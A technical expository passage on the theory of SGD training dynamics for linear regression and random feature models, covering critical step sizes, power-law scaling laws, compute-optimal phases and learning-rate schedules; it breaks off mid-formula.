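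For $\delta>1$ the penalty also damps the sampling noise. At $\delta=4$, a penalty of $\nu=0.0625$ lowers the loss of gradient flow only from 0.333 to 0.325, but it lowers the loss of SGD at $\tau=1$ from 0.521 to 0.493. The best penalty for that SGD run is about 0.11, nearly twice as strong, and gives a loss of 0.488. A penalty tuned for the exact ridge solution is therefore too weak for a model trained with a large constant step.

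### The critical step size

How fast does the loss approach its final value? Suppose that the excess $L(t)-L(\infty)$ decays like $e^{-2\lambda_*t}$. Substituting this into the Volterra equation, and neglecting the gradient-flow term because it decays faster, gives

$$\frac\tau2\int\frac{x^2}{x-\lambda_*}\,d\mu(x) = 1 .$$

The left side equals $\tau/2$ at $\lambda_*=0$ and rises with $\lambda_*$. It makes sense only up to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue $\lambda_-$, where for independent features the integral equals $\sqrt\delta-1+1/\sqrt\delta$. A solution therefore exists only if $\tau$ exceeds

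$$\tau_c = \frac{2}{\sqrt\delta-1+1/\sqrt\delta} .$$

This is the critical step size that Paquette and colleagues found in 2021. It has the same value at $\delta$ and at $1/\delta$.

| $\delta$ | 1 | 2 or 1/2 | 4 or 1/4 | 9 or 1/9 | 100 or 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau_c$ | 2 | 1.78 | 1.33 | 0.86 | 0.22 |

Below $\tau_c$ the equation has no solution, and the slowest direction in the data sets the pace. Noise in the other directions dies out sooner, and what remains late in training is error along eigenvectors with eigenvalues near $\lambda_-$. The excess loss decays like $e^{-2\lambda_-t}$ times a power of $t$. The power is $t^{-3/2}$, because the density of $\mu$ vanishes like a square root at its edge and few directions are as slow as the slowest. An epoch lasts $\tau\delta$, so the rate per epoch is

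$$2\lambda_-\tau\delta = 2\tau\,(\sqrt\delta-1)^2 ,$$

which is proportional to the step size.

Above $\tau_c$ the feedback loop is slower than any single direction. Loss generates noise in all directions, this noise is new loss, and the loop loses strength more slowly than $e^{-2\lambda_-t}$. The memory of past noise then determines the rate, which for independent features is

$$\tau\delta\Big(1-\frac\tau2\Big)\left[1+\frac1\delta+\sqrt{\Big(1+\frac1\delta\Big)^2-\frac{8}{\tau\delta}}\,\right]$$

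per epoch. It falls to zero at $\tau=2$. Paquette and colleagues compare the change at $\tau_c$ to a freezing transition in physics, with the step size as the temperature: on the cold side, the exponent stays frozen at the edge of the spectrum.

At $\delta=4$ the smallest eigenvalue is 0.25 and $\tau_c=4/3$. The rate per epoch is $2\tau$ up to $\tau_c$, where it reaches 2.67. It peaks at 2.72 near $\tau=1.39$ and drops to 1.66 at $\tau=1.75$. The classical worst-case bound, as quoted in the 2021 paper, contains the square of the largest eigenvalue and at $\delta=4$ guarantees convergence only for $\tau$ below about 0.025.

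The 2021 paper reports that the critical step size appears to predict the best one well. This is true at $\delta=4$, where the rates at the two step sizes differ by 2 percent, but not when there are many samples per feature. At $\delta=100$, the rate is 36 per epoch at $\tau_c=0.22$ and 99 at $\tau=1$. In that regime, the one-pass formula predicts the best step size better, since its rate per epoch, $\tau\delta(2-\tau)$, peaks at $\tau=1$.

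### Speed against the final loss

The table continues the example with $\delta=4$, $\rho^2=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$, where both losses start at 1.25. Gradient flow would end at 0.188 and 0.333.

| $\tau$ | rate per epoch | final training loss | final test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.197 | 0.343 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.396 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.375 | 0.521 |
| 4/3 | 2.67 | 0.563 | 0.708 |
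| 1.4 | 2.71 | 0.625 | 0.771 |
| 1.75 | 1.66 | 1.500 | 1.646 |

The critical step size triples the final training loss relative to gradient flow. At $\tau=1.75$ the run is stable, but it ends with higher losses than it started with.

The rates describe the end of a run and understate the speed of the first epochs. At $\tau=1$ the excess training loss falls by a factor of 16 between the first and the second epoch, whereas a rate of 2 would give a factor of 7.4. The difference comes from the power of $t$ in front of the exponential. It also delays the benefit of a large step. With noiseless labels, where the final loss is zero at every stable step size, the training loss is:

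| | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau=1$ | 0.0288 | 0.00179 | 0.000141 |
| $\tau=4/3$ | 0.0375 | 0.00207 | 0.000123 |

The critical step size overtakes $\tau=1$ only in the third epoch, when the loss has already fallen by a factor of several thousand.

With noisy labels and a short run, the best step is smaller still. After one epoch of the noisy example, the test loss is about 0.53 at $\tau=0.25$, 0.455 at $\tau=0.5$ and 0.54 at $\tau=1$. At $\tau=0.25$ SGD has not learned enough of the signal, and at $\tau=1$ it has added too much noise. For a fixed number of epochs, it is therefore better to choose $\tau$ by computing the whole loss curve at several values than by maximising the asymptotic rate. The program from the previous section computes these curves in seconds.

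### Letting the step size decay

A constant step size permanently raises the loss because it keeps adding noise. When the step size varies, the noise strength $\tau(s)$ appears inside the integral in the equation for $L$. Suppose that $\tau(s)$ tends to zero but rescaled time still runs to infinity, and split the integral at $t/2$. Noise from before $t/2$ has had at least $t/2$ to decay, and its total contribution vanishes because $H_2$ has finite mass. Noise from after $t/2$ is multiplied by $\tau(s)$, which tends to zero. The loss therefore converges to $L_0(\infty)$, and the same argument with $H_1$ shows that the test loss converges to $R_0(\infty)$. Paquette and colleagues prove this in the 2022 homogenization paper, also for correlated features and with a ridge penalty. The initial $\tau$ may exceed 2, since only its later values matter for convergence.

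Rescaled time runs to infinity only if the learning rates have an infinite sum, so the decay must not be too fast. Take the family $\tau = 1/(1+cE)$ after $E$ epochs, with $c=1$ for the schedule $n/(n+k)$ from the section on scales. Then $t=\frac\delta c\ln(1+cE)$. The noise part of the training loss falls like $1/(1+cE)$, and the part from the slowest direction falls like

$$(1+cE)^{-2(\sqrt\delta-1)^2/c} .$$

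The slow direction limits how fast training converges once $c$ exceeds $2(\sqrt\delta-1)^2$. At $\delta=4$ this threshold is 2, so $c=1$ is safe. At $\delta=1.2$ the threshold is only 0.018, and training with a schedule that halves the step in the first epoch would take extremely long to learn the slowest directions.

In the noisy example with $c=1$, sampling noise adds about 0.012 to the training loss after nine epochs, compared with 0.188 at a constant $\tau=1$. The test loss is then about 0.344. A constant $\tau=0.1$ does slightly better over the same nine epochs, with 0.340, because at $\delta=4$ even this small step learns most of the signal in that time. The advantage of the schedule shows later. The constant step stays about 0.010 above gradient flow forever, while after a hundred epochs the schedule is within about 0.001. (For spectra with a power-law tail the best schedules look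 different; they belong with correlated features.)

### Does the sampling noise improve generalization?

For least squares, SGD noise can only raise the test loss, as Paquette and colleagues proved in *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?*, so if gradient flow overfits, SGD does too. They add that the increase is often negligible in practice, because it is proportional to the step size and to the final training loss, which is small or zero in large models. Large-scale experiments have often suggested that SGD generalizes better than full-batch training, and many explanations credit the noise, but that explanation can't hold for least squares.

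The paper does find that SGD can be faster. For full-batch gradient descent with well-tuned momentum, the number of epochs grows with $\sqrt\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of $X^\top X$. For SGD at $\tau=1$ it grows with $\bar\kappa$, which replaces the largest eigenvalue with the trace of $X^\top X$ divided by $n$. A few very large eigenvalues raise $\kappa$ greatly but barely change $\bar\kappa$. The ratio $\bar\kappa/\sqrt\kappa$, which the paper calls the implicit-conditioning ratio, estimates how many epochs SGD needs for each epoch of the momentum method. It tends to favour SGD on the image data sets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-5M and on random features computed from them, all of which have a few very large eigenvalues.

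The paper names uncorrelated Gaussian data as a case that favours momentum. For independent features, the ratio of SGD epochs to momentum epochs is $1/|\delta-1|$, so momentum needs fewer epochs only below two samples per feature. SGD needs about twice as many epochs as momentum at $\delta=1.5$ and about a third as many at $\delta=4$.

This speed could explain some of the experimental results. When the computing budget is limited, both methods stop early, and SGD may have the lower test loss only because it has trained further.

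Li and Goldenfeld seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Their DMFT study of linear regression concerns double descent, in which the test error rises as the number of features approaches the number of samples and falls again beyond it. They connect the second fall to the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, which relates the spontaneous fluctuations of a system at equilibrium to its response to a small push. They calculate that the theorem holds for $\delta>1$ and fails for $\delta<1$, where the response keeps its plateau of $1-\delta$. The plateau means that training stays in a subspace fixed by the initialization, and they argue that this restricts how much noise the model can fit. They also write that SGD noise helps when there is a ridge penalty, by letting training escape sharp minima for flatter ones.

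But their equations do not include the sampling noise discussed in this section. The equations are derived by taking the learning rate to zero while each step still uses a fixed fraction $b$ of the data, and in that limit the random choice of samples enters only through its average, $b$. The fluctuations in their theorem come from the initial weight errors. Their result that the theorem fails for $\delta<1$ therefore concerns gradient flow and is not evidence for or against a benefit from noisy updates.

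The derivation also has a weak step, the assumption that the correlation between two late times depends only on the gap between them. Under gradient flow without label noise, the correlation of the weight errors is $\rho^2K_0(t+s)$. This depends on the sum of the two times and, for $\delta>1$, decays to zero instead of settling into steady fluctuations. The plateau of the response and the final losses do not rely on this assumption.

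The remark about ridge regression has a simpler explanation than flat minima. The ridge objective is strictly convex and has a single minimum, so there is no sharp minimum to escape. In the update of Li and Goldenfeld, the data term uses only the fraction $b$ of the samples, but the penalty acts at full strength in every step. On average this is gradient descent with a penalty $1/b$ times as strong. Their formula for the final test loss depends on the ridge strength $\lambda$ and on $b$ only through $\lambda/b$. For $\delta=1$, $\rho^2=\sigma^2=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$ it gives:

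| fraction $b$ of the data per step | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| effective penalty $\lambda/b$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| final test loss | 2.30 | 1.92 | 1.62 | 1.77 |

Reducing the batch size lowers the test loss until the effective penalty reaches its best value, $\sigma^2/\rho^2=1$, and raises it after that. Full-batch training with $\lambda=1$ gives the same test loss, 1.62. In the SGD of Paquette and colleagues, each sample's loss includes a share of the penalty, so the batch size does not change the objective, and the remaining noise can only raise the test loss. The wording of the two papers conflicts, but their equations are compatible.

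Whether the second descent brings the test loss below that of a model that always predicts zero depends on the label noise. For $\delta<1$ the final test loss is $\rho^2(1-\delta)+\sigma^2/(1-\delta)$, which is below the zero model's loss of $\rho^2+\sigma^2$ only if $1-\delta>\sigma^2/\rho^2$. The unregularized simulations of Li and Goldenfeld use $\rho^2=\sigma^2=1$, for which this condition never holds. In those runs the test error falls again as features are added, but only towards 2, the loss of predicting zero.

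Neither argument extends to nonlinear models, where the noise can change which minimum training reaches, as in Fan and Wang's simulations with a sine activation.

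## Correlated features, power-law spectra and random feature models

The explicit formulas so far assume uncorrelated features of equal variance. In real data, a few combinations of features usually account for most of the variance, and the eigenvalues of the feature covariance often decay as a power of their rank. The model then learns at a different speed along each eigenvector of the covariance, and the loss follows a power law in time instead of an exponential.

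### One-pass SGD with a general covariance

Let the data vectors have covariance $C/d$, where $C$ has eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ with mean 1, so that a data vector still has squared length about 1. (In this section $\lambda_j$ is an eigenvalue of the population covariance, not of $S$.) Write $v_j$ and $\theta^*_j$ for the components of the weight error and the true weights along the $j$-th eigenvector. The test loss is

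$$R = \sigma^2+\frac1d\sum_j\lambda_jv_j^2 .$$

The earlier equation for the squared components of the error keeps its form, with the eigenvalues of $C$ in place of those of $S$. Because a new sample is independent of the weights, $R$ replaces $L$ and the cross term with the label noise averages to zero:

$$\frac{d}{dt}v_j^2 = -2\lambda_jv_j^2+\tau\lambda_jR .$$

Solving for each direction and summing gives the one-pass Volterra equation,

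$$R(t) = \sigma^2+\frac1d\sum_j\lambda_j(\theta_j^*)^2e^{-2\lambda_jt}+\tau\int_0^t\Big[\frac1d\sum_j\lambda_j^2e^{-2\lambda_j(t-s)}\Big]R(s)\,ds .$$

The kernel still has total mass $\tau/2$, so in this approximation correlations change how fast training converges but not the stability limit or the final loss.

The change in speed can be large. Suppose half the eigenvalues are 1.8 and half 0.2, with $\tau=1$, noiseless labels and $(\theta_j^*)^2=1$. The solution is

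$$R(t) = 0.78\,e^{-2t}+0.22\,e^{-0.36t}.$$

At $t=5$ the loss is 0.036, more than five times the value $e^{-5}=0.0067$ for uncorrelated features. Under gradient flow the slow part would be $0.10\,e^{-0.4t}$. Sampling noise more than doubles the slow part by transferring error from the fast directions to the slow ones.

### A term that the equation omits

The Volterra equation is an approximation, and with correlated features the error can matter. To see what it omits, let $V$ be the average of $vv^\top$ over the random batches and let $\epsilon=\eta/d$ be the rescaled time that one update takes. For small batches of roughly Gaussian data without label noise, an update changes $V$ to

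$$(1-\epsilon S)V(1-\epsilon S)+\frac{\epsilon^2}{B}SVS+\frac{\epsilon^2}{B}S\,\mathrm{tr}(SV).$$

*Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* drops the middle term and then takes the step size to zero at fixed $\eta/B$, which yields the Volterra equations. The paper justifies dropping the term in two cases. If all the eigenvalues are of order one, the middle term is smaller than the last by a factor of order $1/d$. If the eigenvalues fall quickly, the middle term is quadratic in a small eigenvalue while the last is linear, so the middle term is negligible in the directions with small eigenvalues, which make up the loss late in training.

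Both reasons follow from one ratio. When the matrices share eigenvectors, the ratio of the middle term to the last along direction $j$ is that direction's share of the training loss. Early in training, the strongest direction can account for half the loss, so the omission is not small then.

It affects stability most. Bordelon and Mori (2026), in *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws*, keep every term for one-pass SGD. From here on, let $\lambda_j$ be the eigenvalues of the feature covariance itself, without the factor $1/d$, and let their sum be finite. Rescaled time is then $t=\eta k$ after $k$ updates. With $V_j$ the average of $v_j^2$, each update replaces $V_j$ by

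$$\Big(1-2\eta\lambda_j+\eta^2\frac{B+1}{B}\lambda_j^2\Big)V_j+\frac{\eta^2}{B}\lambda_j\Big(\sum_l\lambda_lV_l+\sigma^2\Big).$$

For Gaussian features this recurrence gives the expected test loss exactly, at any batch size and with any schedule. Looking for a steady state gives the stability condition

$$\frac1B\sum_j\frac{\eta\lambda_j}{2-\eta(1+1/B)\lambda_j}<1 ,$$

whereas the Volterra equation gives $\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_j\lambda_j<2$. For $\lambda_j=j^{-1.5}$ and single-sample batches, the Volterra limit is $\eta=0.77$ and the exact limit 0.52. With batches of 20 the two limits are 15.3 and 1.8, since no batch size allows a step above $2/\lambda_1$. With a few dominant eigenvalues, one should therefore compute the stability limit from the recurrence.

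### A model of limited width

In linear regression the number of trained weights equals the number of features, but a linear random feature model lets the two differ. A fixed random $d\times N$ matrix $F$, whose entries have mean zero and variance $1/N$, mixes the original features into $N$ new ones. Training adjusts only the $N$ weights $w$ on the mixed features, so the effective weights on the original features are $\theta=Fw$. If $N<d$, $\theta$ can only lie in a random $N$-dimensional subspace. As $N$ grows, $FF^\top$ approaches the identity and the model becomes ordinary linear regression.

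The model is a rough stand-in for a neural network of finite width whose weights barely move from their random starting values. Such a network is linear in its weights, with features that are a distorted version of those at infinite width. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, used DMFT to follow its loss in training time, data and width together. Under gradient flow without label noise the weight error obeys

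$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -FF^\top S\,v .$$

The dynamics now involve two random matrices, applied one after the other. The derivation tracks the weight errors, the training residuals, the force the residuals exert on the original features, the force on the trained weights, and the resulting change in $\theta$. The cavity argument therefore has three steps, which add one original feature, one sample and one mixed feature respectively. As before, each step produces a Gaussian force and a memory term.

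The response functions again depend only on time differences, so Laplace transforms solve them. Let $g_j(t)$ be the average unlearned fraction of the signal in direction $j$, with transform $G_j(p)$. Then

$$G_j(p) = \frac{1}{p+\lambda_j\,\psi_n(p)\,\psi_N(p)},$$
$$\psi_n = 1-\frac1n\sum_j\frac{\lambda_j\psi_n\psi_N}{p+\lambda_j\psi_n\psi_N},\qquad \psi_N = 1-\frac1N\sum_j\frac{\lambda_j\psi_n\psi_N}{p+\lambda_j\psi_n\psi_N}.$$

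The functions $\psi_n$ and $\psi_N$ are the response functions $\mathcal R_1$ and $\mathcal R_3$ of Bordelon and colleagues. $\psi_n$ is the quantity $1+J$ from the reduction to Volterra form, which measures how much of a shift in a residual remains after the weights respond. $\psi_N$ is the corresponding quantity for a perturbation to a mixed feature. With unlimited data and width, both equal 1 and $g_j=e^{-\lambda_jt}$. Otherwise they are smaller, which slows learning. With infinite $N$ and all $\lambda_j$ equal, the equations reduce to the Marchenko–Pastur equation.

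Late in training the product $\psi_n\psi_N$ behaves like $rp$ for a constant $r$ that solves

$$\sum_j\frac{\lambda_jr}{1+\lambda_jr} = \min(n,N),\qquad\text{and}\qquad g_j(\infty) = \frac{1}{1+\lambda_jr}.$$

The model learns the directions with $\lambda_j$ well above $1/r$ but not the others. The number of learned directions is roughly $\min(n, N)$.

The test loss also needs the fluctuations around this average. For the covariance of the weight errors at two times, weighted by $\lambda_j$, the double transform is

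$$\hat C(p,p') = \sum_j\lambda_jG_jG_j'\Big[(\theta_j^*)^2+\frac{\hat C_w}{N}+\frac{\lambda_j\psi_N\psi_N'}{n}\hat C_r\Big],\qquad \hat C_r = \psi_n\psi_n'\Big(\hat C+\frac{\sigma^2}{pp'}\Big),$$

where primes mark functions of $p'$. The three terms in the bracket are the unlearned signal, fluctuations from the random projection and fluctuations from the finite sample. $\hat C_w$ is the covariance of the pushes on the trained weights, and it obeys a similar linear equation. For each pair $(p,p')$ one therefore solves a small linear system, and a numerical inverse transform gives the loss at equal times. The equations have the same form whether $d$ grows in proportion to $n$ and $N$ or is infinite from the start. In the second case they are not exact at finite $n$ and $N$, and the variance of the loss between runs falls like $1/n+1/N$.

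The equations describe how the gap between training and test loss grows during training. The gap is of order $1/n$ early on, because most samples still behave like new data. If $N>n$, the training loss eventually decays exponentially to zero while the test loss levels off. In simulations with 128 samples, wider models reached this plateau sooner, but increasing the width beyond a certain point did not lower the plateau.

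They also explain why averaging several small models is a poor substitute for one large model. With equal eigenvalues, unlimited data and training time, and $N=d/2$, the loss of a single model is half the signal power. Averaging the predictions of infinitely many such models, each with its own projection, only reduces the loss to a quarter of the signal power, because averaging removes the variance due to the projection but not the bias. Averaging two models gives a loss of 0.375 of the signal power, whereas a single model with $N=d$ reaches zero loss.

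### The same result from two resolvents

*Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence* arrives at these formulas by random matrix theory. Under gradient flow in plain linear regression, the excess test loss is

$$(\theta^*)^\top e^{-tS}\,C\,e^{-tS}\,\theta^* .$$

For uncorrelated features, $C$ is the identity, so the two exponentials combine and the eigenvalues of $S$ are enough to evaluate the expression. In general, $C$ and $S$ do not commute. Taking the Laplace transform of each exponential separately gives a product of two resolvents, $(p+S)^{-1}$ and $(p'+S)^{-1}$, with $C$ between them.

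A deterministic equivalent is a fixed matrix that can replace a random one in any well-behaved average. Equivalents for a single resolvent were known. The paper finds one for products of the form

$$(p+AM)^{-1}\,D\,(p'+MA)^{-1},$$

where $A$ and $D$ are fixed and $M$ is random with no preferred directions. The answer is not the product of the two separate equivalents. Both resolvents contain the same random matrix, so there is an additional term, which the paper obtains by summing the diagrams that connect the two sides across $D$. For linear regression without label noise, the result is

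$$\hat C(p,p') = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_j\lambda_j(\theta_j^*)^2G_jG_j',\qquad \gamma = \frac1n\sum_j\lambda_j^2\,\psi_n\psi_n'\,G_jG_j' .$$

Two independent data sets would give the sum alone, and the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ accounts for using the same data on both sides. When $N$ is infinite, moving the $\hat C_r$ term in the DMFT equation above to the left-hand side gives exactly this result. For finite $N$, the paper applies the equivalence twice, averaging first over the data and then over $F$, and recovers the full DMFT solution.

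The link to response functions comes from the S-transform, a function that free probability theory assigns to a random matrix. For products of matrices with unrelated eigenvectors, the S-transforms multiply. In a resolvent, each random factor then has a simple effect: one may replace it by its average if one also multiplies $p$ by its S-transform. The sample covariance contributes $1/\psi_n$, the projection contributes $1/\psi_N$, and

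$$G_j(p) = \frac{s}{sp+\lambda_j}\qquad\text{with } s=\frac{1}{\psi_n\psi_N}.$$

The S-transform is therefore the reciprocal of a response function. When the remaining samples and features cancel much of any perturbation, $\psi$ is small, $s$ is large, and the model behaves as if it had trained on the population for a shorter time.

The equivalence also goes beyond the 2024 DMFT paper, which treats the sampling noise only for one-pass SGD. It gives the memory kernels for multi-pass SGD with correlated features and limited width. Let $D(p)=\sum_j\lambda_j/(\lambda_j+sp)$, which counts the directions that the model resolves at scale $p$. For a kernel written as a mixture of exponentials $e^{-xu}$, the transforms are

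$$\text{training: }\ \sum_j\lambda_j-p\,D(p),\qquad \text{test: }\ \sum_j\lambda_j-\frac{p}{\psi_n(p)}\,D(p).$$

As in the Volterra equations, one evaluates the kernels at $u=2(t-s)$ and multiplies them by $\tau$. Since $\psi_n<1$, noise raises the training loss more than the test loss at first, as it did for uncorrelated features. For test data with a different covariance, one changes $D$ in the two-resolvent formula. The paper relies on earlier proofs and numerical evidence, including the work on homogenized SGD, to support the claim that SGD follows the reduced model, and does not prove it.

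### Power-law spectra

Suppose now that

$$\lambda_j = j^{-b},\qquad \lambda_j(\theta_j^*)^2 = j^{-a},$$

with $a$ and $b$ both above 1. The exponent $b$ says how fast the variance of the features falls, and $a$ how fast the signal falls. A large $a$ means an easy task, in which a few strong directions carry nearly all the signal.

With unlimited data and width, training learns direction $j$ once $\lambda_jt$ exceeds about 1, so by time $t$ it has learned roughly the first $t^{1/b}$ directions. The loss is the signal in the remaining directions, which scales as $t^{-(a-1)/b}$. With limited data or width, the same tail sum starts at $n$ or $N$, so the loss at the end of training falls as $n^{-(a-1)}$ or $N^{-(a-1)}$, and these exponents do not depend on $b$. For $a=1.5$ and $b=1.25$, the loss falls as $t^{-0.4}$ in time but as $n^{-0.5}$ and $N^{-0.5}$ in data and width. The simulations of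 Bordelon and colleagues with these values match these exponents. Early in training, the corrections for finite width or data shrink as $1/N$ or $1/n$, whatever the task.

For easier tasks, learned directions also contribute, because training never learns them perfectly. The paper then gives the exponent $\min(a-1,2b)$ for both data and width. This is right for data, where the finite sample multiplies the sum $\sum_j\lambda_j(\theta^*_j)^2g_j(\infty)^2$ by a constant, about $b$. For width it holds only for the average over many random projections. Solving the paper's own late-time equations for a single projection gives

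$$\sum_j\lambda_j(\theta_j^*)^2\,g_j(\infty),$$

with one factor of $g_j$ instead of two, and the exponent is $\min(a-1,b)$. Equal eigenvalues provide a check: a random $N$-dimensional subspace of $d$ dimensions misses a share $1-N/d$ of the signal, not the square of that share. The two versions differ only when $a>b+1$, which does not include the simulated values above.

These exponents determine how to spend a computing budget. One-pass training for a rescaled time $t$ costs about $\mathcal W=Nt$ at a fixed learning rate and batch size. If $a<b+1$ and the loss is the sum of a time term and a width term, the best split is

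$$N\propto\mathcal W^{1/(1+b)},\qquad t\propto\mathcal W^{b/(1+b)},\qquad \text{loss}\propto\mathcal W^{-(a-1)/(1+b)} .$$

Training time should therefore grow faster than model size. Bordelon and colleagues compared this law with linearized residual networks, a type of image classifier, on CIFAR-5M. They measured $b=2.0$ and $a=1.15$, for which the law predicts a loss proportional to $\mathcal W^{-0.05}$, and the networks' loss matched this closely. The loss fell considerably faster when they trained the same architectures normally, allowing the features to change, so the formula describes only networks with fixed features.

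### When finite width and sampling noise interact

The split above assumes that the effects of time and width simply add. Paquette, Paquette and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, analysed the same random feature model under one-pass SGD with constant step size and noiseless labels, and found two further terms. In the present notation, where their data exponent is $b/2$ and their target exponent is $(a-b)/2$, the loss for $b>1$ is, up to constants,

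$$t^{-(a-1)/b}+N^{-\min(a-1,b)}+N^{-1}t^{-(b-1)/b}+\tau\,t^{-(2b-1)/b}.$$

The third term matters only for $a>b+1$. It arises because the projection slightly mixes the original directions, so a share of the strong signal proportional to $1/N$ ends up in slow directions of the projected model, where training removes it late. The fourth term is the sampling noise. The memory kernel $\sum_j\lambda_j^2e^{-2\lambda_ju}$ falls like $u^{-(2b-1)/b}$, so the effect of noise from the start of training decays only at this rate.

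Which terms matter at the optimal split determines the phase:

| Phase | Condition ($b>1$) | Terms that balance | Best width | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | $a<b+1$ | time and width | $\mathcal W^{1/(1+b)}$ | $\mathcal W^{-(a-1)/(1+b)}$ |
| II | $b+1<a<2b$ | time and mixing | $\mathcal W^{(a-b)/a}$ | $\mathcal W^{-(a-1)/a}$ |
| III | $a>2b$ | noise and mixing | $\mathcal W^{1/2}$ | $\mathcal W^{-(2b-1)/(2b)}$ |

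Phase II shows how the exponents come about. For a fixed budget, $t=\mathcal W/N$. A larger $N$ shortens training and raises the first term, but it lowers the mixing term, which becomes $\mathcal W^{-(b-1)/b}N^{-1/b}$. The best $N$ makes them equal:

$$t^{-(a-1)/b} = N^{-1}t^{-(b-1)/b}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad t=N^{b/(a-b)},\qquad \mathcal W=N^{a/(a-b)} .$$

Substituting back gives the entries in the table. At this point the pure width term $N^{-b}$ is a smaller power, so it becomes worthwhile to enlarge the model before it is near its capacity. With $a=2.8$ and $b=1.5$, a thousandfold increase in budget is best split into 25 times more width and 40 times more training time, which reduces the loss by a factor of 85. The loss therefore falls as the budget to the power $-0.64$. Without the mixing term the exponent would be $-0.67$, which is faster than the achievable rate.

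In phase III the exponent no longer depends on $a$, so making the task easier does not improve the scaling. Sampling noise, rather than the remaining signal, determines the exponent. The remaining regions have $b<1$. There the sum of the eigenvalues grows with the number of features, so the largest stable learning rate falls. This adds two more subphases of phase I and a phase IV with two subphases, for seven regions in all.

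### The best learning-rate schedule

A decaying learning rate removes the sampling noise but slows the learning of the remaining signal. Bordelon and Mori computed the schedule that best balances these two effects for a run of $T$ updates, with $T$ fixed in advance. Their model uses the $N$ strongest features instead of a random projection, so the signal in the omitted features acts as extra label noise and is included in $\sigma^2$.

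For a constant learning rate the excess loss is about

$$(\eta T)^{-(a-1)/b}+\frac{\sigma^2\eta}{B}.$$

The best $\eta$ shrinks as the run gets longer, and the excess falls like $T^{-(a-1)/(a-1+b)}$. To improve on this, let $\chi(t)$ be the sum of the learning rates still to come after update $t$. Noise from that update decays during the rest of the run and contributes $\eta(t)^2\chi(t)^{-2+1/b}$ to the final loss, up to a constant. The schedule that minimises the total for a given $\chi(0)$ makes this contribution the same for every update. Since $\eta=-d\chi/dt$, this means

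$$\chi(t)\propto(T-t)^{2b},\qquad \eta(t)\propto\Big(1-\frac tT\Big)^{2b-1}.$$

The total noise is then proportional to $\chi(0)^{1/b}/T$, while the unlearned signal is $\chi(0)^{-(a-1)/b}$. Balancing the two gives $\chi(0)\propto T^{b/a}$ and an excess loss of $T^{-(a-1)/a}$. This balance is feasible if $a>b$, the "easy phase", and the starting learning rate then shrinks like $T^{b/a-1}$.

In the hard phase, $a<b$, the formula would require learning rates that grow with $T$, which would make training unstable. The best schedule instead stays at the largest stable rate for most of the run and then decays. The decay lasts a fraction $T^{-(b-a)/(2b-1)}$ of the run, and the excess loss falls like $T^{-(a-1)/b}$. A schedule that decays as a fixed power of the update count has no better exponent than the best constant rate, even with a tuned prefactor. Knowing the length of the run matters because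 the noise should be reduced at the end.

To check this, Bordelon and Mori numerically optimised all the learning rates in the exact recurrence. For $a=3.5$ and $b=2$, the excess loss fell with exponent $5/7\approx0.71$ under the best schedule and $5/9\approx0.56$ under the best constant rate, as predicted. For $b=5$, the exponents were $1/2$ and $1/3$. An alternative for easy tasks is to keep the learning rate at its maximum and increase the batch size during the run, which reaches the same loss with the same number of samples but far fewer updates.

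Experiments with deep networks also varied the run length. For residual networks classifying CIFAR-5M images, the best starting learning rate of a decaying schedule hardly changed with run length, as in the hard phase. For language models with 125 million parameters, it fell with longer runs, as in the easy phase. This agreement is suggestive, but the language models used Adam, which rescales each weight's step, and the theory covers plain SGD.

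### Noise that does not come from the batches

*Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (Kramp, Lindner and Helias, 2026) uses DMFT for power-law spectra with a different kind of noise. The noise is a constant random forcing of variance $2/\beta$ per unit time, added to gradient flow on a fixed data set with a penalty on large weights and no random projection. After long training, the weights follow a Bayesian posterior distribution, so the theory connects training curves with Gaussian process regression. Its memory kernel is again the function $\psi_n$, with the penalty included.

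All the true weights have equal size in the analysis, so $a=b$. The unlearned signal falls like $(nt')^{-(b-1)/b}$, where the clock $t'$ belongs to a loss summed over samples and $nt'$ corresponds to the rescaled time $t$. The forcing adds a variance that grows like $t'^{1/b}$. The test loss therefore has a minimum, and for a weak penalty it lies at

$$t' = \frac{\beta\,(b-1)}{2b},$$

independent of the number of samples and features. Simulations with 100 samples, 100 features and $b=1.5$ followed this line as $\beta$ varied. A stronger penalty limited the later rise in the loss but barely moved the minimum.

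This rule does not apply to SGD. The random forcing has the same strength in every direction and never weakens, whereas SGD noise is proportional to $\lambda_j$ and to the current loss. Sampling noise alone therefore does not cause this steady growth of the error.

### Steps of fixed length

Many practical optimizers control the length of each step separately from the size of the gradient. Lavie, Lauditi and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling*, studied the simplest version, normalized SGD, which divides the gradient by its length. They derived a DMFT for one-pass training of a random feature model on power-law data, in the limit where $d$, $N$ and $B$ grow in proportion.

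The effective learning rate is the base rate divided by the gradient length, so it rises as training progresses. Let $s$ be the accumulated effective learning rate, which plays the role of rescaled time. With unlimited width and large batches, the loss falls like $s^{-r}$ with $r=(a-1)/b$, and the squared gradient length like $s^{-(r+1)}$. Hence

$$\frac{ds}{dt}\propto s^{(r+1)/2}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad s\propto t^{2/(1-r)},\qquad \text{loss}\propto t^{-2r/(1-r)}\quad\text{for } r<1 .$$

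For $a=1.5$ and $b=1.25$ the exponent rises from 0.4 to 1.33. At $r=1$ the loss falls exponentially, and for $r>1$ the formula predicts that it reaches zero in finite time. Simulations and the numerical DMFT solution followed these laws at first, but the acceleration stops once the growing learning rate reaches the stability limit.

What happens next depends on the width and the batch size. If $N<d$, the model can't represent the whole target, so the gradient never vanishes and the effective rate settles at a finite value. For wider models with moderate batches, the rate settles where the sampling noise is only just stable,

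$$B = \sum_j\frac{\eta h_j}{2-\eta h_j},$$

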